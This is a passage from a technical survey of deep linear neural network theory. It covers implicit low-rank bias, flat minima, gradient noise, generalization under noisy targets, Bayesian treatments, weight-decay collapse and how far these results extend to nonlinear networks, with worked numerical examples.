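In a three-layer network that must satisfy $2k_1+k_2=2$, training selects $k=(1,0)$ if all weights start nearly equal, since then $t_1\approx t_2$. If the weights of the second input start three times as large, $t_2\approx t_1/3$, and training selects $(0,2)$ because its norm is about $\tfrac23t_1$, compared with $t_1$ for $(1,0)$. In this example, training favors the solution with the smaller norm, but the norm itself depends on the starting weights.

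The greedy description does not apply to these networks, according to earlier work by Pesme and Flammarion that Zhao and colleagues build on. The path still goes from saddle to saddle, but coefficients that have grown can return to zero.

### A perturbed target

Low-rank bias can also appear during training when the data determine the final map. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (Wang and Chou, 2026) examines whether this bias persists when a fully observed target contains an error. It defines a matrix's effective rank as the sum of its singular values divided by the largest. Earlier work had shown that, during gradient descent, the effective rank stays close to that of the target's best low-rank approximation for a period of time.

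Suppose the true target is $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, but a three-layer network trains on $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.1)$, where the 0.1 is an error, and all layers start at $0.01\,I$. By the mode equation, the network learns the strong mode after about 50 units of time and the error after about 1,000. Between those times, it computes almost exactly the true target. It eventually fits the error, which raises its effective rank from 1 to 1.05.

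Wang and Chou prove that such an interval persists when the perturbation is small enough, and they bound how far its ends move. They assume that the true target is symmetric positive semidefinite, the starting weights are small equal multiples of the identity, the steps are small, and the gaps between the target's eigenvalues are large enough. The result supports stopping early, but it does not mean that a network trained to convergence is unaffected by the error.

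### Flat minima and large steps

Even when the data fix the map, training still has to select one of its many factorisations. The stability limit $2/\eta$ on the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) rules some of them out. These are the limits for three global minima of the running example, trained on half the loss:

| Layers $(W_1,W_2,W_3)$ | Sharpness | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
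| balanced | 7.56 | 0.265 |
| $(T,\,I,\,I)$ | 9 | 0.222 |
| $(10\,T,\;I,\;0.1\,I)$ | 404 | 0.005 |

A run with step 0.24 could settle at a balanced minimum but not at the other two.

*Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) shows that the flattest minima of linear networks are nearly balanced, meaning that the signal's gain does not change drastically from one layer to the next. At these minima, neighbouring layers also share a singular vector, which creates a path through the network for the signal with the largest end-to-end gain. The balance is only approximate because the strongest mode sets the sharpness. In the running example, multiplying the weak mode's strength by 1.2 in $W_1$ and dividing it by 1.2 in $W_2$ leaves the sharpness at 7.56.

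Training can reach flat minima without large steps. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) studies networks with one output. Marion and Chizat prove that the sharpness of any minimum is at least a bound that grows linearly with depth, and that gradient flow ends at a minimum whose sharpness is within a constant factor of this bound. The constant depends on how unevenly the inputs vary, but not on the width or depth. The gradient flow result holds for small starting weights and for residual networks, whose layers start near the identity. For small starting weights, they also find that every layer is close to rank 1 and that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers align.

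A flat minimum alone is not evidence that large steps selected it. To test this, one can repeat the run from the same unbalanced weights with different step sizes. If the step size determines which minimum training reaches, the final sharpness changes with $\eta$ and stays below $2/\eta$.

The step size can also affect the map itself. In the completion problem with $\varepsilon=0$, the sharpness of a balanced two-layer solution is about $x$ when the missing entry $x$ is large. With a step size of 0.01, $x$ cannot stably grow much beyond 200, even from an initialization where it would diverge to infinity under gradient flow.

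### Noise in the gradient

Stochastic gradient descent can keep changing the weights after the loss has stopped falling. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained linear networks to reproduce their inputs, using targets $y=x+\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise. The best map is the identity, which two layers can represent as $W_2=W_1^{-1}$ for any invertible $W_1$. Each layer was the identity plus a trainable matrix, so the simplest solution set all the trainable matrices to zero.

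The mechanism is visible with one weight per layer. On the curve $w_2w_1=1$ the error on each example is just the noise, and with inputs and noise of variance 1, the gradient for one example has an average squared size of

$$4\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)=4\Bigl(w_1^2+\frac1{w_1^2}\Bigr).$$

Training with steps of size $\eta$ behaves approximately as if the loss had an extra term, $\eta/4$ times the average squared size of the batch gradient. The loss is constant along the curve of solutions, so only the extra term affects movement along it, and this term is smallest at $w_1=\pm1$. In the experiments, the weights first fell onto the curve and then drifted slowly along it to one of these two points.

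For matrices, minimising the extra term gives $W_1^\top W_1=\Sigma_\xi^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma_\xi$ is the covariance of the noise. The singular values of $W_1$ are the fourth roots of the noise variances. For example, if two outputs have noise variances 1.6 and 0.4, the singular values are 1.12 and 0.80 in the first layer and their reciprocals in the second. If the noise is equal in all outputs, the singular values are all 1, so the layers are orthogonal matrices.

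With 16 inputs and outputs, the trained layers closely followed both predictions. In three-layer networks, the first and last layers depended on the noise as predicted, while the middle layer had equal singular values. Weight decay on the trainable matrices moved the layers towards the identity, but with unequal noise they never reached it.

The same calculation applies to a two-layer version of the running example. With equal noise in both outputs, the extra term is proportional to $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, which is 6 for balanced weights and 7 for $(T,I)$. Equal noise therefore favours balanced weights, as weight decay does, but it doesn't shrink the map.

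When the noise variances are unequal, this mechanism leads to a different solution than a preference for flat minima would. With variances 1.6 and 0.4, the predicted factorisation of the identity has sharpness 2.85, while the flattest has sharpness 2. An experimenter can also check whether the layers drift slowly while the end-to-end map stays the same, and whether the end point changes with the noise covariance.

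How the weights are parameterized also affects which solution training selects. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each trainable matrix as a product of two matrices, the products shrank to zero without weight decay, because each factor's gradient contains the other factor, so the gradient noise vanishes when both are zero. They have not proved that stochastic gradient descent converges to the predicted points, and the predictions were inaccurate in some cases where the input and noise covariances do not commute.

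### One-way jumps under weight decay

With weight decay and three or more layers, gradient noise can also change the rank of the map by moving the network between local minima that keep different numbers of modes. Wang and Jacot proved in 2023 that stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but not back, if the step size and weight decay are small enough.

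The smaller root of the mode's equation under weight decay may explain this. With three layers, a mode shrinks to zero if its strength $w$ in each layer is below this root, about $\mu/y$. A random batch replaces $y$ with a noisy estimate. If no batch ever gives an estimate above 3 and $\mu=0.42$, a mode with $w<0.14$ shrinks at every step and never returns. However, an unlucky run of batches can push a learnt mode below the threshold, and it then shrinks to zero as well.

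The jumps appear as abrupt falls in the rank of the map, long after the network has fitted the data, and the rank never rises again. Low rank is useful only up to a point, because strong enough noise can also remove a mode needed to fit the data.

### Conditions for each prediction

Most of these predictions require small starting weights. In the completion problem with $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, a two-layer network that starts from tiny random weights ends near $x=2$. If it starts from $W_1=3I$ and $W_2=0$, it behaves almost like a single layer and $x$ stays below 0.01, which gives the Frobenius completion, with no preference for low rank.

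| Prediction | Conditions | Outcome when a condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| smallest nuclear norm | commuting measurements, start at a tiny multiple of the identity, tiny steps | often a lower effective rank at a higher nuclear norm |
| greedy growth of the rank | tiny starting weights, a unique strongest direction at each stage | a map that depends on the start |
| diverging missing entry at $\varepsilon=0$ | balanced weights, positive starting determinant, tiny steps | an entry that can stay finite |
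| flat minimum through large steps | a step too large for sharper minima to be stable | the imbalance of the starting weights remains |
| factorisation set by noise | errors in the desired outputs, random batches, long training | the layers stay where they first fit the data |
| one-way jumps to lower rank | weight decay, at least three layers, strong but bounded noise | the network stays at the rank it first reached |

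## Predicting error on new data

Suppose that a fixed matrix $\bar W$, the true map, generates the outputs, and that the training outputs also contain random errors. With whitened inputs, the network then fits the target $T=\bar W+Z$, where $Z$ comes from the errors. If new inputs vary equally in all directions, the average squared distance between the network's output and the true one is

$$\text{test error}=\lVert W-\bar W\rVert^2 .$$

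Without a bottleneck, $W=T$ at every global minimum, so the test error there is $\lVert Z\rVert^2$ at any depth, the same as for ordinary least squares. A deep network can achieve lower test error only if training stops before the minimum, if a penalty or a narrow layer moves the minimum, or if the data do not fully determine the map.

Suppose the true map in the running example is $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, so the 1 in the target is an error. For three layers starting at $0.01\,I$, the learning times found earlier give a test error of 4 until $t\approx50$, nearly 0 from then until $t\approx99$, and 1 after that. A single layer learns the same fraction $f$ of both modes at any time, so its test error is $4(1-f)^2+f^2$, which never falls below 0.8.

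### How noise changes the modes

Random errors also tilt the modes of the true map and make them look stronger. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, calculate both effects for large matrices. Let $A\le1$ be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and choose units in which the entries of $Z$ have variance one over the number of inputs. The singular values of $Z$ alone then fill a band from $1-\sqrt A$ to $1+\sqrt A$. A true mode of strength $\bar s$ stands out from this band only if $\bar s>A^{1/4}$. In that case it appears in $T$ with strength

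$$\hat s=\frac{\sqrt{(1+\bar s^2)(A+\bar s^2)}}{\bar s},$$

and its directions overlap with the true ones by

$$O=\frac{\bar s^4-A}{\bar s^2\sqrt{(1+\bar s^2)(A+\bar s^2)}} .$$

The overlap $O$ is the product of the cosines of two angles, one between the true and observed input directions and one between the true and observed output directions. It is zero for modes below the threshold, so these modes are completely hidden in the training data.

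With half as many outputs as inputs, the noise band runs from 0.29 to 1.71 and the threshold is 0.84. A true mode of strength 3 appears with strength 3.25 and overlap 0.92.

If the network has learnt this mode up to strength $s$ and the noise modes up to strengths $s_j$, its test error is

$$\bar s^2+s^2-2s\,\bar s\,O+\sum_js_j^2 .$$

The noise modes only add to the error, because their directions are unrelated to the true ones. The mode equation gives $s$ and $s_j$ at any time, so this formula gives the test error throughout training.

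### One signal mode and five noise modes

Take the signal mode above and five noise modes with strengths 1.6, 1.3, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The overlap formulas are exact only for large matrices, but we can use them for a small illustration. Three layers start at scale 0.01, aligned with the target, and train on half the loss. The times are those at which the network has learnt half of each mode, and the errors are those after it has learnt the whole mode:

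| Last mode learnt | Time | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 16.46 | 9.00 |
| signal, 3.25 | 31 | 5.90 | 1.67 |
| noise, 1.6 | 62 | 3.34 | 4.23 |
| noise, 1.3 | 76 | 1.65 | 5.92 |
| noise, 1.0 | 99 | 0.65 | 6.92 |
| noise, 0.7 | 142 | 0.16 | 7.41 |
| noise, 0.4 | 247 | 0.00 | 7.57 |

The best time to stop is just before the network has learnt the whole signal mode, when the mode's learnt strength is $\bar sO=2.75$. The test error is then $\bar s^2(1-O^2)=1.42$. The exact moment matters little, since the error rises only to 1.67 and stays there until the first noise mode appears. A single-layer network's test error is 4.14 at best.

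In a network with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the noise is much more harmful. The squares of the entries of $Z$ sum to about 50, so after training to convergence the test error is more than five times that of a network that always outputs zero.

Lampinen and Ganguli tested their formulas on networks of this size with two and four weight matrices. The test curves closely matched the predictions when the starting weights were aligned with the target. From random weights, the networks lagged behind the predicted curves, especially with four matrices, but their lowest test error was close to the predicted value. They conclude that the best test error depends on the strengths of the true modes and hardly at all on network size.

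### Where to cut the rank

Since the network learns the modes in order of observed strength, stopping early limits the rank of its map. The edge of the noise band is not the best place for the cut. Learning a mode completely lowers the test error only if $\hat s<2\bar sO$, which is equivalent to

$$\bar s^4-(1+A)\,\bar s^2-3A>0 .$$

For $A=\tfrac12$, fitting a mode completely reduces the error on new data only if its true strength is above 1.48, or equivalently if its observed strength is above 1.98. A mode with an observed strength between 1.71 and 1.98 contains some signal, but fitting it completely gives a higher error than leaving it out.

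Lampinen and Ganguli also describe a method that is better than early stopping when the true map has several modes. It computes the singular value decomposition of $T$, sets every mode inside the noise band to zero and shrinks each of the others to its best strength, $\bar sO$. In terms of the observed strength this is

$$\frac1{\hat s}\sqrt{(\hat s^2-1-A)^2-4A}\,.$$

Gradient descent cannot adjust the modes separately. With true modes of strength 3 and 2, it has already overfitted the stronger one by the time it learns the weaker one. Its best test error is then 3.00, compared with 2.75 for the shrinkage method.

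The same analysis explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than real ones. Replacing the outputs of the 100-input network with pure noise of the same total variance lowers the strongest mode from 3.25 to about 1.85, so the training loss starts to drop roughly 1.8 times later.

The theory also shows when a network benefits from learning two tasks together. A task with a single mode of strength 0.8 is impossible to learn alone because that strength is below the threshold. If the task shares its input direction with another of strength 3, the two together have one mode of strength 3.10, well above the threshold, which is 1 with twice as many outputs. Lampinen and Ganguli prove that the benefit depends on the tasks' input directions and strengths, not on their output directions.

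### Inputs that are not whitened

When the inputs are not whitened, gradient descent learns some input directions faster than others even with a single layer. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve this case for one output. Let $\lambda$ be the eigenvalue of $XX^\top$ for one input direction, and let $\rho$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by that of the errors. Starting from zero weights, this direction contributes

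$$e^{-2\lambda t}+\frac{(1-e^{-\lambda t})^2}{\lambda\rho}$$

to the test error, up to a common factor. The first term is the signal still to be learnt, and the other is the noise already fitted. The sum is smallest at $t=\ln(1+\lambda\rho)/\lambda$.

For $\rho=5$ and $\lambda=1$, the contribution to the error falls from 1 to 0.17 and ends at 0.2, so training too long adds little error. For $\lambda=0.1$, it falls only to 0.67 and ends at 2. The best stopping times are 1.8 and 4.1, so no single stopping time is best for both directions. Still, the error with early stopping came within 3% of the error with the best possible penalty on the squared weights, and no method can beat that penalty when the true weights and the noise are Gaussian.

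The number of small eigenvalues depends on $\alpha$, the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about $(\sqrt\alpha-1)^2$, which is 0.17 for $\alpha=2$, 0.09 for $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and 0 for $\alpha=1$. Overfitting is therefore worst when there are as many examples as inputs, and having more or fewer inputs reduces it. If there are fewer examples than inputs, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the eigenvalues is zero. The weights never change in the corresponding directions, so training cannot undo the harm that large starting weights do to the predictions.

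Depth has little effect on the predicted error on new data. Advani and Saxe show that with one output and small starting weights, the additional layers speed up or slow down learning in every direction by the same factor, and they expect early stopping to work about as well as with one layer. For several outputs and unwhitened inputs, *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes closed-form solutions for the weights as intractable and instead studies the final test error of two-layer networks.

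With several outputs, a true mode can also become visible in the learnt map and then disappear again. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyses this for a single weight matrix learning a true map with one mode, from inputs that are strong in some directions and weak in others. The mode becomes visible early through the strong directions, and noise fitted along the weak directions later hides it. In the paper's simulations with 500 inputs, a mode of strength 6 appeared and disappeared as predicted. If all input directions are equally strong, a mode that has appeared stays visible.

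### Averaging over all networks that fit

Bayesian treatments sample networks instead of training them. They draw all the weights from Gaussian distributions and keep only the draws that fit the training data exactly. The remaining networks are samples from the posterior, and their predictions on a new input have a mean and a variance. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, calculated both for networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, found exact formulas for networks with one output and any depth, width and number of examples.

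The mean prediction uses the smallest weight vector $\theta_*$ that fits the data, as in least squares without hidden layers. Depth and width affect only the variance, which comes entirely from input directions that the training data do not cover.

Suppose there are $P$ examples, $d_0>P$ inputs, and $H$ hidden layers of width $N$, and that each weight's variance before fitting is one over the size of the layer below it. Compared with a network without hidden layers, the variance is larger by a factor $u^H$, where

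$$1-u=\frac PN\Bigl(1-\frac{\nu}{u^H}\Bigr),\qquad \nu=\frac{d_0}{P}\,\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2 .$$

The number $\nu$ estimates the squared length of the true weight vector. The data reveal only its part in $P$ of the $d_0$ directions, so we scale up the length of that part. For $P/N=\tfrac12$ the factor $u^H$ is:

| Hidden layers | $\nu=\tfrac14$ | $\nu=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.69 |
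| 2 | 0.54 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.21 |
| limit of infinite depth | 0.25 | 4 |

Without hidden layers, the data affect the weights only in the directions they cover. In a deep network, all directions share the scale of the hidden layers, so fitting the data also sets the typical size of the predictions in directions the data do not cover. As the depth grows, that size approaches the size estimated from the data.

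The test error of a single network drawn from the posterior is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so depth lowers it if $\nu<1$ and raises it if $\nu>1$. Width has the opposite effect, because a very wide network behaves like one without hidden layers. Li and Sompolinsky's simulations agreed with the formulas. They also found that if the weights start with a variance $\sigma^2$ greater than 1, the error grows without limit as depth increases once $\sigma^2(1-P/N)>1$.

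Hanin and Zlokapa judge networks by the Bayesian evidence, the probability that random weights would produce the training data. More depth always raises the evidence, even where it also raises the test error. When width is much larger than both depth and the number of examples, only the effective depth $HP/N$ matters. Ten hidden layers of width 1,000 with 100 examples have effective depth 1, as do five such layers with 200 examples. For $\nu=\tfrac14$, both have a variance factor of 0.57. Doubling the number of layers therefore has the same effect on the variance factor as doubling the number of examples.

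With isotropic Gaussian inputs, a true vector of length 1 and errors of variance $\tau^2$, we can work out the test error at infinite depth from their posterior. For $\alpha=P/d_0<1$ it is

$$2(1-\alpha)+\frac{\tau^2}{1-\alpha}.$$

(Hanin and Zlokapa print $1/\alpha-\alpha$ instead of $2(1-\alpha)$, which would require $\theta_*$ to have length 1 even though it covers only a fraction of the directions.) The error grows without limit as $P$ approaches $d_0$. Beyond $d_0$, the error is $\tau^2/(\alpha-1)$, which falls as $P$ increases. With more examples than input dimensions, only one map fits best, so depth and width no longer affect the error. Averaging the predictions of many networks removes the variance, and with it any effect of depth.

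### One step of gradient descent

Depth can also help by changing the features that a later regression uses. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) train a very wide network for one step and fit the outputs by ridge regression on the activations of hidden layer $l$. The step strengthens the direction that correlates with the desired outputs by an amount proportional to $l(l+1)(2l+1)/6$. This factor is 1 for the first hidden layer, 5 for the second and 14 for the third, so deeper layers change much more.

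The new prediction is the old one multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This partly undoes the shrinkage from ridge regression but adds noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the step never beats a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. It can help if the inputs vary much more in one direction and the desired output depends on that direction. For example, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that with a fifth as many examples as inputs, and 11 times as much variance in that direction as in the others, the step helps when the squared effect of that direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, the errors followed their formulas.

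### Recovering signals from few measurements

In medical imaging, a network often has to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) study a linear version of this problem in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*. Each signal $x$ has $d$ entries but lies in an unknown subspace of dimension $k$, much smaller than $d$. The measurements $y=Mx$ have $m<d$ entries, and the network learns to compute $x$ from $y$ by training on pairs $(x,y)$.

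The training measurements span only $k$ of the $m$ possible directions, so gradient descent without a penalty does not change how the first layer acts on the others. If a new measurement contains noise in those other directions, the network passes it on to its output. Weight decay removes this problem by multiplying the unused part of the first layer by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the penalty. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the unused part shrinks tenfold in about 23,000 steps.

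The theorem by Laus and colleagues assumes that the measurements nearly preserve the lengths of signals in the subspace, that the weights start from a common Gaussian initialisation, and that the hidden layers are wide enough. The required width grows with $d$, the depth and the condition number of the training signals (the ratio of their largest to their smallest nonzero singular value). Under these assumptions, training has two phases with high probability. First, the training error falls at a geometric rate to a level set by the penalty. Then it stays near that level while the response to the unused directions shrinks almost to zero. The number of steps grows like $1/(\eta\lambda)$, so a more accurate reconstruction takes longer.

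If the noise in each measurement has standard deviation $\tau$, the test error with weight decay is at most about $\tau\sqrt k$, plus terms that vanish with a smaller penalty and a wider network. Without weight decay, a network that fits the training data well has an error of at least about

$$\tau\Bigl(\sqrt{d(m-k)/m}-\sqrt k\Bigr).$$

For $d=200$, $m=100$ and $k=5$, these are $2.2\,\tau$ and $11.5\,\tau$, up to constant factors. In an experiment with these dimensions and five layers, the network trained with weight decay was also much more robust to noise.

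The penalty kept the training error in the experiments from falling below roughly 10 to 20 times $\lambda$. Deeper networks suppressed the unused directions faster, which the theorem does not explain. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for signals that lie only approximately in a subspace, because their condition number is very large.

### Data that are not Gaussian

Most of these formulas assume Gaussian noise or Gaussian inputs. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how much this assumption matters, though none directly tests the early-stopping formulas for deep linear networks. For penalised regression with independent input features, *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) finds that the test error depends only on the features' mean and variance when large values are rare enough. The Gaussian predictions fail when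 the features have infinite variance.

*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) compares a theory derived for Gaussian data with training on 100 samples of gene-expression data, each with 200 features. The theory accurately predicted the end point of training but not its speed, although it correctly predicted how the speed changes with the starting weights.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) studies the lowest test error that any method could reach when a nonlinear network generates the outputs. Replacing many kinds of non-Gaussian inputs with Gaussian inputs of the same covariance did not change this error. For MNIST images, the prediction was off when there were few examples, because the theory ignores a few input directions with far larger variance than the rest. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the Bayesian formulas to nonlinear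 networks and compares them with sampled networks on several data sets. The predictions were most accurate when the number of examples was at most about the network width.

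## Checking how far the results carry to nonlinear networks

The derivations so far rely on the layers multiplying to one end-to-end matrix. A nonlinear function between the layers takes this away, as we can see on the layers $(T,I,I)$ of the running example. The common nonlinearity ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. If we apply it after the first and second layers, the network computes $(2\max(x_1,0),\ \max(x_2,0))$, which is a different matrix in each quadrant of the input plane:

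| | $x_2>0$ | $x_2<0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1>0$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ |
| $x_1<0$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ | $0$ |

These are the four stationary maps of the linear network, and here a single setting of the weights uses all four. The hidden layers also have less freedom than in the linear network. The layers $(T,-I,-I)$ have the same product as $(T,I,I)$, but with ReLU they output zero for every input. Reordering the hidden units or rescaling one by a positive number still leaves the function unchanged, but a general change of basis does not.

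The exact formulas therefore fail, but nonlinear networks may still behave roughly as they predict.

### Collapse under weight decay

The solution with weight decay predicts that a deep linear network becomes the zero map when the penalty is large enough. A single layer never does, because its weights shrink without reaching zero. In 2022 Ziyin and colleagues tested this difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network with about ten million weights, for 100 epochs in batches of 256, and compared it with linear regression and deep linear networks as the weight decay grew. ResNet18 fell to the level of a trivial model, which gives the same output for every image and so gets 10% of them right. The deep linear networks did too, but linear regression never did. A strong penalty shrinks all the outputs of a regression by nearly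 the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same.

The agreement is only qualitative. The exact solution covers networks with a single output, so it doesn't predict the penalty at which ResNet18 should collapse. The depth to use in the formula is also unclear, because ResNet18 has shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers. Ziyin and colleagues expect it to behave like a linear network with a depth between five, the number of bottlenecks where the signal has to pass through a weight matrix, and 18, its number of layers.

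In a smaller experiment, Ziyin and colleagues tested whether common initialisations start a deep network too close to the bad minimum at zero. They trained ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on 1,000 examples of a linear function of five inputs, and varied the strength of the function. When the function was weak, both networks stayed at the trivial solution for all 10,000 steps, while linear regression always did better.

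We can prove that this minimum exists without assuming linearity. Suppose that $|\sigma(z)|\le c|z|$ for the nonlinearity $\sigma$, as for ReLU and tanh, and let $\rho^2$ be the sum of all squared weights. The outputs of a fully connected network with $L$ layers are then at most of order $\rho^L$, so

$$F\;\ge\;\lVert Y\rVert^2-C\rho^L+\mu\rho^2$$

for some constant $C$. With three or more layers, the right-hand side is above $\lVert Y\rVert^2$ for small $\rho>0$, so the origin is a local minimum.

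In a later test, Yunis (2026) varied the weight decay in an image classifier (VGG), an image generator (UNet), a speech recogniser (LSTM) and a language model (Transformer). The test appears in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes measurements first published in 2024. Increasing the weight decay first lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices and then made all their weights collapse towards zero, which is the order that the linear formula predicts. The penalty at which collapse began differed between the networks, and these values are hard to compare with $\mu$. VGG used stochastic gradient descent, but the others used AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Moderate weight decay sometimes improved the results on new data.

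The threshold formula does not carry over to these networks. They have no single end-to-end linear map, so the modes and the equivalent penalty on the map's singular values are undefined.

### Escape from the origin

The formulas for how long a linear network takes to leave the origin need the layers to stay balanced. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* works out how fast a nonlinearity upsets the balance. The rate depends on

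$$\varphi(z)=z\,\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z),$$

where $z$ is the signal that a unit receives. For linear units this is zero, and for ReLU it is zero except at the kink. For tanh it is about $-\tfrac23z^3$, which is only $-7\times10^{-7}$ at $z=0.01$. Near the origin, a tanh network is thus almost balanced, and the paper proves that it stays so until it has escaped.

This gives the escape time for smooth nonlinearities. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at order 1, the time is proportional to

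$$\frac1\Gamma\quad(r=1),\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}\quad(r=2),\qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}}\quad(r\ge3),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the length of the average of $y\,x$ over the data. A ten-layer network with three small layers therefore needs about twice as long when $\varepsilon$ is halved, as a three-layer linear network does.

For each $r$ from 1 to 6, the formula's unknown constant was fitted at the smallest starting scale, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales. Further tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs, with class labels or chosen functions of the images as targets. A constant fitted to one MNIST run also predicted the CIFAR-10 escape times.

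The strength $\Gamma$ can be small even if the target has strong features. Suppose the target is the sum of two equally strong tanh features of whitened Gaussian inputs. Each feature contributes a vector to $\Gamma$, and the two vectors add. If the features' directions are 150 degrees apart instead of 90, the sum is 2.7 times shorter and the escape takes 2.7 times as long. In experiments that rotated two features this way, the escape time grew by the predicted factor. If the contributions cancel completely, or if the target has no linear part, as with $y=x_1^2-1$, the formula does not predict the escape time.

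The network also leaves the origin only once, with all the features growing together. This agrees with the linear theory, where a network with one output has a single mode. The result covers only the first escape, and only for one output. In linear networks the same equations describe every later plateau, but in a tanh network the signals grow until $\varphi$ is no longer negligible, and the approximate balance no longer holds.

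### Later stages of learning

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies which networks go on to further plateaus. It starts from a construction that works for any nonlinearity. Copying one hidden unit of a narrow network at a stationary point, and splitting its outgoing weights between the two copies, gives a wider network that computes the same function and still has zero gradients. If two units have equal weights, they receive equal gradients and stay equal, so the network continues to behave like a narrower one.

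A wide network can therefore move from a saddle where it acts like a network with $h$ units to one where it acts like a network with $h+1$. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. In linear networks, the number of effective units is the rank.

Which unit or direction grows first depends on the architecture. In a two-layer linear network, the directions of the strongest mode grow fastest, and they grow at the same rate in all units, so two units that start at 0.01 and 0.02 keep the ratio 1:2. In networks that are quadratic in each unit's input weights, such as attention layers without the softmax function, growth is more like $\dot v=v^2$. When the unit that starts at 0.02 reaches 1, the other has only grown from 0.01 to about 0.02, so one unit learns at a time.

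Zhang and colleagues checked two consequences in simulations with three modes in the target. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting values closer together. Widening a linear network hardly changed its loss curve. When the modes were equally strong, linear networks kept only the first plateau, while the attention model still had its plateaus, but shorter.

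Tanh networks are an exception. They are nearly linear early in training, so their weights become almost rank one, as in a linear network. But a rank-one weight matrix does not make a tanh network act like a single unit. For example, $\tanh z+\tanh 2z$ is not a multiple of a single tanh, whereas $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3z)$. So the tanh network need not stay near the path to the next saddle, and it probably has no saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

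The growth-rate analysis covers only two-layer networks. For deeper ones, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture and simulations, many of which also show plateaus. The linear argument fails for nonlinear networks at the step that rotates the hidden layer to make any rank-one matrix equivalent to a single hidden unit.

### Bad stationary points for a linear target

When a linear network is trained on the squared loss, every local minimum is global, and with two layers every saddle is strict. Neither statement holds for ReLU networks, even if the target is linear.

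The running example already has a bad minimum. Let $W_1=T$, and let all entries of $W_2$ be $-1$. The second-layer units then receive $-2$ on one training example and $-1$ on the other, so both units output zero, and they still do after small changes to the weights. The loss is therefore 5 throughout a neighbourhood of this point, although $(T,I,I)$ fits the data perfectly.

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, analyse a case where every unit is active on half of the inputs. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is $a^\top x$, and the network is

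$$f(x)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1^\top x)-v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2^\top x).$$

It can fit the target exactly, because $a^\top x=\mathrm{ReLU}(a^\top x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a^\top x)$. For positive $v_1$ and $v_2$, they prove that the only other stationary points are

$$v_1w_1=(c+1)\,a,\qquad v_2w_2=c\,a,\qquad c>0\ \text{ or }\ c<-1,$$

and that all of these are non-strict saddles.

For $c>0$, the two units together compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a^\top x)$. The network is right on half the inputs and outputs zero on the other half. Both units are inactive on the inputs it gets wrong, so the gradient is zero for every weight.

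The loss falls very slowly along the descent path from such a point. Adding the same small vector $\delta$, perpendicular to $a$, to $v_1w_1$ and $v_2w_2$ changes the output only for inputs close to the boundary $a^\top x=0$, because the two changes cancel wherever both units are active. For $\lVert a\rVert=1$ and $c=1$, this lowers half the mean squared error from 0.25 by about $\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(24\pi)$, which is 0.000013 when $\lVert\delta\rVert=0.1$.

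Training can still avoid these saddles. Tinaz and colleagues prove that if the two output weights start with opposite signs, gradient descent from small random weights converges to a global minimum at a geometric rate with high probability. The number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. In a run with the output weights fixed at 1 and $-1$ and the other weights starting near $1.5a$, gradient descent ended at a non-strict saddle.

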